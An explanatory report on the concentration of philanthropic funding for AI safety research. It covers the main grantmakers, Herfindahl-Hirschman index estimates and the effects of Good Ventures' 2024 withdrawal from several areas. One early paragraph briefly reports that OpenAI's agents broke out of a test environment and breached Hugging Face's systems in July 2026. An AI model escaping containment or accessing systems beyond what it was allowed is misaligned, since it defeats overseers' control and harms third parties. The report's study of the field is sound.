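# Concentration of AI safety funding and its effects on research

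## Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Others look for signs that models deceive the people who run them, or design controls that should hold even when a model tries to get around them. Policy work covers law, computer hardware and keeping models secure. A good deal of this research happens outside the companies that build AI, in nonprofits, think tanks and universities, and philanthropists pay for much of it. Most of their money has come from a few donors, with the largest share from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist.

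Some people in the field worry that a few funders with similar views will back similar work, and that researchers who depend on them will keep their criticisms to themselves. Others think a few funders who know the subject well may choose better projects than many who don't.

Funders define AI safety differently, so anyone adding up the field's funding has to choose one of their definitions or write another. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the work into visibility (seeing what AI systems can do), safeguards (technical and policy protections) and capacity (people and institutions). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists datacenter certifications, liability laws and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a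 long-standing donor to the field. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, groups AI's effects on young people with the safety of models.

### Companies, governments and philanthropists

AI companies employ their own safety teams. Researchers on these teams can study a model before outsiders see it, and they are paid by the company that will sell it.

Governments fund AI safety research by running institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute, and by making grants. For example, the American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5m for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model).

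Philanthropy pays mostly for people who work for neither government nor the AI companies. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) describes an interview in which Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended that role. He said that government is not "going to move as fast" and that, as for the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, depends on philanthropic money, including a large grant from Coefficient. Its chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises alongside two researchers from METR, another nonprofit.

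Tuna argues more broadly in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that governments have to justify themselves to voters and companies to shareholders, while a philanthropist can back research that might take decades or come to nothing. Her own grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (2025), described a drawback of this freedom when it announced its new name. An unprofitable company eventually runs out of money, it observed, whereas philanthropy has "poor feedback loops" and no mechanism that pushes money toward better uses. A donor who misjudges a field can therefore keep funding it badly until the money runs out.

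Some projects combine company, government or philanthropic money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which dates from October 2023 and totals just over $10m, combines money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations. The UK institute's larger Alignment Project also pools money from different kinds of funders. A single research group can draw on many of these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's fund, a Georgetown University research centre and the AI Safety Fund as the group's main supporters in 2025. However, the argument about concentration is mainly about philanthropy.

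### Donors and grantmakers

A donor provides the money, and a grantmaker decides who gets it, often on someone else's behalf. A field can have one donor and many grantmakers, or many donors who all take the same grantmaker's advice. Relying on one donor exposes the whole field to changes in that person's wealth or views, while relying on one grantmaker exposes it to that team's mistakes about the research, even if there are many donors.

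Moskovitz and Tuna give through Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011, which has no staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that instead of hiring any, they set up a project with GiveWell, which evaluates charities. That project grew into Coefficient Giving, whose specialists look for work to fund and recommend grants to the couple. They usually find this work through their own research and less often through open applications. By Manifund's count, 43 of the 119 people who work on grants at Coefficient are on AI teams. Tuna describes the approach as investing in expert grantmakers and "trusting their judgment", which is also how she came round to AI. She says her heart was in global health and she did not at first feel the urgency that her colleagues felt about AI.

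Coefficient Giving's staff choose what to fund, but the couple who provide most of the money still set limits on its use. Tuna chairs Coefficient, and Good Ventures can turn down its recommendations. Coefficient acknowledged in 2025 that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue, and gave the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Such opportunities need other donors, and Coefficient advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety.

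Tallinn's money takes another route, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019. SFF has no permanent team of experts picking grants. For each round the funders agree on four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications and meet several times to discuss them, as Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains. The S stands for simulation. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the mechanics, which run roughly like this:

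1. Each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, meaning a curve that states how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve will usually fall, since an applicant's first $50,000 tends to matter more than its tenth.
2. Tallinn draws curves as well, but his are about the recommenders. They state how much he values deferring to each of them.
3. Software combines the two sets of curves and simulates what would happen under many different ways of delegating the money.
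4. The recommenders argue, revise their curves and run it again. Tallinn can then make some final adjustments.

Nobody takes a majority vote, so an applicant can do well with a few strong supporters. In 2025 twelve recommenders worked in three groups. Three of them, on a track about AI and freedom, recommended about $1m for PIBBSS, a research organisation whose full name is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The six on the main track recommended $12,000 for it. (That small figure need not mean disapproval. Once somebody has met most of an applicant's needs, the next dollar is worth less to everyone else too.)

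Tallinn still keeps a good deal of control. He publishes his priorities for each round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guide for 2026, he or an SFF adviser also chooses the "speculators", around 40 people who make small, fast grants, and an applicant needs one of those grants to be guaranteed a place in the round. Funders "always have final say" on whether to pay.

In both cases, a rich person delegates grant decisions but keeps a veto. Coefficient's grantmakers are professionals who share an employer and a strategy, and they can build up knowledge over years and look for gaps. SFF's recommenders are part-timers who change from round to round, and each can support work that the others aren't enthusiastic about. The two cases have overlapped since 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round. He is paying for a little under half of it. Counting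 by donor would add this money to the couple's share, while counting by grantmaker would attribute it to SFF's recommenders.

### The other funders

Most of the remaining large funders distribute other people's money, and a few are donors with their own staff. These profiles draw on Manifund's digest unless another source is cited.

- Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. Its reports on the private Frontier AI Fund go to those donors and not to the public, as its fundraising post *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains.
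- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit and formerly Polaris Ventures, concentrates on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt, pays mainly for academic research, and much of its AI money goes to making AI more capable or more useful.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools several donors' money to move fast on new openings in governance, alignment and evaluations, by its own description in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. It has about one full-time member of staff.
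- Manifund is a website where applicants post proposals in public. It also does regranting, which means giving several individuals budgets of a donor's money to grant on their own judgement.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 mostly small grants to individuals and new projects between 2017 and August 2026, when its parent, EA Funds, announced that it was closing and launched a Transformative AI Fund to take over much of its work.
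- The OpenAI Foundation gives under the heading of "AI resilience", in a programme that the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. At the start of November 2026 it had no application route for safety work and had not published a list of these grants.

Money moves between the funders on this list. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants itself. The Long-Term Future Fund put much of its last money into Lightcone Commons, a new platform that has its own version of the S-process and is also backed by Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. Applicants can therefore approach more funders than there are separate sources of money.

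### How the money arrived

Before 2015 a few individuals, including Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel, kept a handful of small institutes running. Open Philanthropy entered in 2015, when, as Tuna recalls, most people considered the risks speculative. The Long-Term Future Fund followed in 2017 and SFF in 2019. SFF's first round distributed about $2m, and its two rounds in 2021 totalled more than $19m, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, started a large new fund, which ended when the exchange collapsed that November. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work. The next year Coefficient's giving across all its causes, most of them unrelated to AI, grew by over half and passed $1bn, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation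 began to commit money, and a still larger potential source emerged. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is not known how much of that will go to safety research.

### Four ways few funders could shape research

If a few people control most of the money, this could change what researchers do in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

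*Selection* is about who gets money. All grantmakers select, and they are meant to turn down weak proposals. But when there are few funders, a rejected applicant has few others to ask, so one team's error can hold back a whole line of work. Coefficient Giving, for example, has said it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI had raised the value of technical safety research. It wrote in 2025 that it was playing catch-up and was glad AISTOF had been funding some of that work in the meantime. Evidence of selection's effects would be good projects that asked for money and did not get it.

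*Anticipation* shapes research before anyone applies for a grant, because researchers propose what they expect funders to like. The projects they drop never appear in a list of rejections. Funders give many indications of what they want. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, lists initiatives that the grantmaker wants to see. EA Funds argues that funders of new projects often decide first what they want built and only afterwards find someone to build it, which works for ideas the funder has already had. EA Funds had an incentive to make this argument, since it was raising money for a fund with open applications at the time. Anticipation can also have a chilling effect, in which grantees hold back criticism or unpopular work because they fear losing money, though nobody has told them to.

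A funder can also leave (*exit*) for reasons unrelated to the research. FTX's funding ended because the exchange failed. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems never to have materialised. When there are few funders, others are less likely to cover the gap, and a group may have to shrink or close however good its work is. Exit is the easiest of the four to study because it usually has a date, which allows a comparison of before and after.

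*Framing* is the funder's power to define what counts as safety. Coefficient classes a course that trains newcomers as AI safety spending. A study of how chatbots affect teenagers would fit the OpenAI Foundation's programme but probably not Coefficient's. If one funder is large enough, jobs, conferences and research agendas can end up named after its categories, and people who work on something else may stop thinking of themselves as part of the field. This is hard to test because any test must start from a definition of AI safety, and the public grant lists are already sorted under the funders' own headings.

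## Measuring how concentrated the funding is

Competition regulators' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Applied to funding, it is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share of the total. A single funder gives an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal funders give 100. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

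The HHI squares each funder's share so that a long list of tiny funders doesn't make funding look less concentrated than it is. If one funder gives 90% of the money and ten others give 1% each, there are eleven funders, but the HHI is 8,110 and the effective number of funders is 1.2. Dividing the HHI by 100 gives the percentage chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder, here 81%.

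These calculations are quick to do in a spreadsheet, but it takes longer to decide which money counts as AI safety funding, how to count a dollar that passes through two funders, and whether to count donors or grantmakers.

### Choosing the boundary and the list

In *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, Campos and Schiff define the sector fairly narrowly, as philanthropy about artificial general intelligence and existential risk, and trace its origins to the early 2000s. A broader definition could include the OpenAI Foundation's work on young people, government programmes, or the salaries of safety researchers at Anthropic.

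Which funding to count depends on the question. If the concern is that a rejected researcher has nowhere else to apply, the measure should exclude salaries at AI companies, because they aren't grants that researchers can apply for. Manifund's bulletin takes roughly this approach. Its main table covers philanthropic funders, and it lists government and company programmes separately, including Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250m over five years for British research.

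These are the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, with shares and totals calculated from them. The Astralis Foundation, based in the UK, pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. The GTR AI Safety Fund is the grant programme of the German investor Jan Beckers.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | 2026, expected ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
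| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | blank | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | blank | – | 10 | 0.5% |
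| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |
| **HHI** | **5,408** | | **3,297** | |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | | **3.0** | |

Coefficient's share alone contributes 72.2², or about 5,218, of the 5,408 points for 2025. Longview adds 112, and all other funders together add fewer than 80. Funding that year was slightly more concentrated than if two equal funders had provided all of it. Also in 2025, Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and said that other funders could correct its blind spots.

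US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. AI safety philanthropy was at three times that level in 2025 and would still be far above it in 2026. The comparison is loose because regulators chose 1,800 with firms that might raise their prices in mind, and it doesn't show when concentrated funding starts to harm research.

### How good the figures are

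Coefficient's row dominates the calculation, so an error there matters most. Manifund got the $409m for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324m from its AI fund and $85m from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85m may have nothing to do with AI. But the AI list is also incomplete, because Coefficient later said it had committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, which is more than the list's total. Using $324m instead of $409m raises the effective number of funders only from 1.8 to 2.1.

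The $1bn figure for 2026 is less reliable and probably too high for AI safety alone, because it covers Coefficient's allocation to catastrophic risks of all kinds, including engineered pandemics. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports Alexander Berger's figure of $2bn for everything Coefficient will give away in 2026, with about half going to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. If another $1bn went to AI safety, hardly anything would be left for Coefficient's other causes.

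Adding up individual grants gives a lower figure. Coefficient's two public lists showed about $287m for 2026 by the autumn. Manifund names three commitments missing from those lists: $160m to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70m over two years to Redwood Research, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The total of about $527m is a minimum, since it excludes grants Coefficient had not yet published and any made later in the year. With this figure, Coefficient's share falls to 38% and the effective number of funders rises to 4.7.

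Several other rows for 2026 are uncertain. Longview's $200m was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250m is Manifund's extrapolation from "$130m+" in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising, and those grants cover biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of models. Macroscopic's $30m for 2025 was its total giving that year, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and some of Macroscopic's giving goes to animal welfare.

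The small rows also have gaps, but these hardly matter. AISTOF publishes no annual totals, so its $15m for 2025 is an estimate. Doubling it would lower the HHI by about 260 points. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing more than 100 grants from over the years, but it matches the fund's other records for 2025. Tripling the fund's $1.2m would change the HHI by less than 50 points. The blank for Astralis matters a little more, because Astralis raised and gave out more than $30m in its first 18 months. If $20m of that fell in 2025, the effective number for that year would be 2.0.

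Money that passes through two funders should count once. AISTOF's grants through Manifund came to $2.8m in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2m to Lightcone Commons. Subtracting these two sums, and excluding BlueDot because of its $25.6m three-year grant from Coefficient, raises the 2026 HHI from about 3,300 to about 3,350. Manifund is therefore right that the overlaps don't change the big picture.

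### How far the boundary moves the result

| Version of the count | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, bulletin's figures | 72% | 5,410 | 1.8 |
| 2025, only Coefficient's AI fund | 67% | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| 2026, bulletin's figures | 54% | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,160 | 2.4 |
| 2026, Coefficient at $527m | 38% | 2,150 | 4.7 |
| 2026, companies and governments added (invented figures) | 27% | 1,320 | 7.6 |

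The last row is illustrative, because AI companies mostly don't disclose what their safety teams cost. It assumes that companies and governments together spend as much as all the philanthropists, in five equal parts. That would bring the HHI below 1,800, as would around $650m of additional funding from many small sources. The choice of which funding to count can therefore make the field look concentrated or not, so it is worth checking what an HHI figure includes before interpreting it.

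Much less funding is available to a researcher with an idea that no funder has asked for. Manifund marks six funders as taking general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself. Together they expect to give $142m in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient isn't among them, although it has open calls on particular subjects. The effective number of funders within this group is 3.1, about the same as for the whole field, but the largest is SFF, with 45% of the group's expected giving. Lightcone Commons has 32%, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz put money into both.

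Concentration also looks different when measured by number of grants instead of dollars. Five funders reported how many grants they made in 2025, and Coefficient made 232 of the 511, or 45%. Manifund's platform, with about 1% of the money, funded 144 projects. In 2026 BlueDot overtook both by number, with more than 1,200 grants averaging about $7,000. Dollars better show who could sustain a large laboratory, but the number of grants may be more useful for seeing who decides whether a newcomer gets a start. The Long-Term Future Fund's decline from 100–200 grants a year to 20, for example, barely affects the HHI in dollars.

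### Donors or grantmakers

The table counts grantmakers rather than donors, except for a few donors who run their own foundations. Counting donors requires tracing each grant to whoever paid for it, which pooled platforms make possible in principle. When two funders on Lightcone Commons want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $10m and the other $5m, the first pays two thirds of the cost.

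Moskovitz is paying $29m of SFF's main round in 2026, and Lightcone Commons expected about $5m from him when it launched. If all of Coefficient's money comes from him and Cari Tuna, then adding these sums to it, and counting Tallinn's money in the two rounds together, brings the couple's share to 56% and the HHI to about 3,490. A cruder method, which merges Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons into one funder because they share a donor, gives an HHI of 3,950 but also credits the couple with Tallinn's money. Longview, Astralis and AISTOF each pool money from several donors, so splitting them up would lower the HHI slightly.

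The bigger uncertainty is how much of Coefficient's money comes from other people. TNW reports that the couple's Facebook fortune supplied the overwhelming majority of the roughly $7bn that Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. In late 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, a critic publicly wrote that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving it influenced. A staff member speaking for its AI governance and policy team replied that this was untrue, especially for that team. They said the team and its colleagues on catastrophic risks had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year.

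Part of the disagreement was about what "influenced" means. The critic wanted to exclude grants that other donors would have made anyway, and offered to bet that Good Ventures would account for more than 90% of the remaining money in 2024. The staff member cited a large pooled project as a counterexample. The critic estimated that other funders were putting about $20m a year into it and that Open Philanthropy deserved credit for half of that, or $10m a year. Good Ventures was giving about $600m a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so it would take about three such projects to raise other funders' share to 5%.

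That arithmetic is reasonable for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but the $600m included global health and other causes unrelated to AI. Tens of millions from other donors is a small part of $600m but could be a much larger part of the AI budget. The critic accepted that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Neither published a figure for AI safety alone.

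The effective number of donors behind the 2025 total depends on the missing figure. It is 2.0 if 95% of Coefficient's $409m came from the couple and the rest from 20 donors giving equal amounts, and 2.8 if the couple supplied 80%. The staff member also wrote that the other donors turn down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. This suggests that they exercise some judgement of their own, and that treating Coefficient as a single decision-maker slightly overstates the concentration.

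### Weiss-Blatt's map and the Trace database

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of AI safety, has spent years tracing who funds the field. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier tally of more than $1bn from a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that somebody had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. A funding total can't establish that, because people may distrust AI for their own reasons, regardless of who funds the think tanks.

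Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 totals about $2.9bn, with some 71% of it going through Coefficient Giving. That share alone puts the HHI above 5,000, however the other 29% is divided, so there would be fewer than two effective funders. The 71% isn't comparable with the 72% in Manifund's 2025 figures, because Weiss-Blatt adds money that funders have already given to money they are projected to give. Such a total doesn't correspond to any one year, and a funder can increase its share by announcing large plans. If Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026 are added together in the same way, Coefficient's share is 58%.

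Readers who want a different count can make one using Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026. Anyone can download its records, which are free of copyright restrictions. By November, its records covered $3.5bn across more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders, going back to 2007. A user can compute the HHI for a single year, exclude a funder, or calculate the share of an organisation's recorded funding that comes from its largest donor.

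Manifund uses AI to do most of the sorting of Trace's grants by cause, and warns that it may make mistakes. Where a funder doesn't report its donations, Manifund enters a best guess for the whole fund, so most of AISTOF's $47m is a lump sum, with only 9% broken down into grants. Money is easiest to trace to a recipient when the funder publishes every grant. Trace's total grew from $2.8bn at launch to $3.5bn within about three months, partly because Manifund keeps finding old grants, so downloads from different months may show different totals for the same year.

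### Whether concentration is falling

The older totals show growth, but they can't give an HHI because they don't break spending down by funder. They also differ in what they count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several of them. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9m in 2017. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put spending by effective altruists, a narrower group, at about $40m in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10m to $50m for 2020. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy against climate change in 2023, at $9bn to $15bn, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024, which implies about $450m to $750m for AI safety that year.

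Between the two years in Manifund's table, the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 3.0. The figure for Coefficient, the largest funder, more than doubles, though some of that increase comes from the switch to a broader category. Its share falls because other funders are growing faster, or say they will. SFF's annual total, for example, was between $33m and $41m from 2023 to 2025 and then rose to $64m, largely because Moskovitz joined.

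Most of the apparent fall in concentration depends on funding that is hard to verify. The OpenAI Foundation has not published its grants, and Longview directed about $75m across all causes in 2025. If we exclude the Foundation, count Longview at $75m and keep Coefficient at $1bn, the effective number for 2026 is 2.1. That is just above the 2025 figure, and about the same as the 2025 figure would be with an estimate for Astralis included. Concentration has probably fallen, since Coefficient's $1bn is likely too high, but the fall could be anything from slight to large.

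The HHI also doesn't measure whether funders' wealth depends on the same assets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI, as the OpenAI Foundation certainly is. If so, a crash in AI shares could cut several funders' budgets at once, even when the index shows that funding is well spread.

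## What one donor's withdrawal changed in 2024

The best documented case of the largest funder changing its mind began on 14 June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some areas and, by default, enter no new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and less than 10% of its grants in any one field.

Good Ventures said it had expanded fast over the previous couple of years and that working in so many areas "has stretched us too thin". It wanted to fund fewer strategies that its leaders found more convincing and had time for. It said the decision was its own, not that of the staff at Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient Giving was then called), and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It also planned to keep increasing its total giving. Funders usually withdraw because they think the work is poor or because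 they are short of money. By its own account, Good Ventures had neither reason, so the case comes unusually close to showing the effect of a donor's preferences alone.

Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, described the consequences in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post on a forum for effective altruists. He apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise and said his staff would now need a stronger case before recommending anything that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. He also wrote that such heavy reliance on one funder, especially in work on catastrophic risks, "represents a structural risk". He argued that more donors would make a field's funding steadier, partly because the money would come from more places and partly because Good Ventures would spend less time and energy on being so disproportionately large. Open Philanthropy had planned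 to work more with other donors once it was giving away as much as Good Ventures wanted to spend. It brought that plan forward, advertised for someone to lead the work, and invited donors who might give more than $1m a year to new causes to get in touch.

### The areas Good Ventures left

Neither organisation published a full list of the exits. Berger named one area, digital minds, which is research on whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. A commenter also listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Some of the exits were in AI. The overall budget for farm animals stayed the same.

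One exit affected the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in how to reason well, many of whom worried about AI early. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, learned that Good Ventures would no longer fund Lightcone, which operates the discussion site LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Good Ventures also withdrew from part of AI policy. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy" and thought they might shift.

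"Withdrawal" describes some of these cases better than others. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds as a possible new area, so researchers in that field mostly lost money they might have received later. Open Philanthropy had begun withdrawing from part of Lightcone's work before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records two grants totalling $2.96m over two years, with $2.59m for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

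### Moskovitz's reasons and Habryka's

Answering questions under Berger's post, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that every area Good Ventures funded, even a cheap one, took some of his energy, which he found harder to spare where he lacked conviction. For example, he had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet persuaded him. He contrasted this with the couple's national political work, which he believed in even though it made him anxious about retribution.

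He also wrote that he couldn't know every grantee, yet felt responsible for what they did, "reputationally or otherwise". Good Ventures had first tried to cut more selectively, but that failed because he couldn't predict well enough, when a grant was made, whether he would later regret it. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default, so he stopped funding whole categories, including work that he thought probably did more good than harm.

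The donor's comments on digital minds show how hard it was to determine his reasons for withdrawing. He first wrote that such research encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He then retracted the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. Later he said that he did think digital minds deserved moral concern, and that he hoped another funder would both support the research and explain it to the public.

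Habryka thought "focus" was the wrong word for the change. Lightcone could no longer get a grant from Good Ventures, even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded and wanted to concentrate on. He thought Good Ventures had blacklisted "specific methods, associations or conclusions". In a 2025 podcast, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

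Habryka had lost funding, so he had a grievance as well as first-hand knowledge. The podcast's hosts call the episode "pretty one sided" and say nobody involved was happy about it. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed less than the word "blacklist" suggests. Moskovitz accepted that he had cut in broad strokes, and said the cuts fell where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was highest. Habryka said he had not meant to accuse anyone of lying, though he thought Berger's post should have been clearer about what kind of policy this was. They still differed over how much reputation explained the cuts. Moskovitz objected several times that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, and said he also had limited energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence.

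One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had been about areas that Good Ventures was keeping. If Moskovitz had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, AI safety would have been an odd area to keep. This fits his own account better than Habryka's, although reputation could still have decided the cases where he was unsure of the work. The distinction probably mattered little to the people who lost funding, because on either account a group could lose its funding because of its associations and couldn't get it back by writing a better research plan.

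### Whether Open Philanthropy discouraged other funders

Habryka also accused Open Philanthropy of helping to create the dependence that Berger now called a risk. He had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed to let donors other than Jaan Tallinn give money through a similar process. Open Philanthropy declined to fund this work and, he said, discouraged him from doing it several times. Most recently, about 14 months before the announcement, he waited six months for an answer. Staff then told him, before asking how much he needed, that they would fund only LessWrong.

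Another commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that gave away his money, and that the system wouldn't really be independent of Open Philanthropy if Open Philanthropy funded it. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that the purpose was to attract more donors. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave Tallinn to pay.

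Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded him. He wrote that they both wanted more funders, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost. While FTX's founders were giving, he had felt that the field would soon have multiple funders.

The claim about discouragement rests mostly on Habryka's memory of private conversations, though the 2023 exit grant is consistent with it. If his dates are right, the refusal came slightly before the change he describes in Moskovitz, so Open Philanthropy's grantmakers may have refused on their own judgement. If so, a second donor who took their advice would not have helped Habryka. Moskovitz did eventually give through the process Habryka was working on, since his money for SFF's 2026 round goes through software that Lightcone helped to build.

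### Who found other money

Of the fields that lost funding, digital minds did best. In a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a commenter reported that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some money to replace it, with no long-term commitments. In May 2025, eleven months after the announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) introduced a consortium of Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic. The consortium offered fellowships for researchers and career changers, and invited proposals for applied projects.

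A second call followed in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered grants typically starting at between $50,000 and $2m, and research fellowships of one or two years. It also listed several mentoring programmes that had begun supporting work in the field in the past year, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired people for it. The field therefore grew after Good Ventures turned it down, but interest in AI consciousness was rising anyway, and the field might have grown faster with a larger funder. Longview considers the small number of people working on the subject to be the main bottleneck, so a delay of about a year in paying for fellowships could matter more than the sum suggests.

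The animal work that Good Ventures said it would stop funding in the same announcement had more mixed success in finding new donors. The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. Replacement funding in each area seems to have depended on whether another rich donor already cared about that area.

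Lightcone Infrastructure survived on donations from individuals. By its own account, its annual spending had fallen from about $8m to about $3m by the end of 2023, but it lost FTX's money in the same period, so Good Ventures' withdrawal can't explain the whole drop. Lightcone reported that in 2025 it spent $3.1m more than it earned, including $1m of mortgage interest postponed from 2024, and that donations almost exactly covered the gap. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's last grants to it had averaged about $1.5m a year.

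This replacement money was less secure. Lightcone needed about $2m for 2026, and Habryka expected to close it if he couldn't raise $1.4m. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows an undated total of $1,457,155, just above the $1.4m, but this covers only one donation platform. The appeal also took work, since Habryka's post to donors was almost 15,000 words long.

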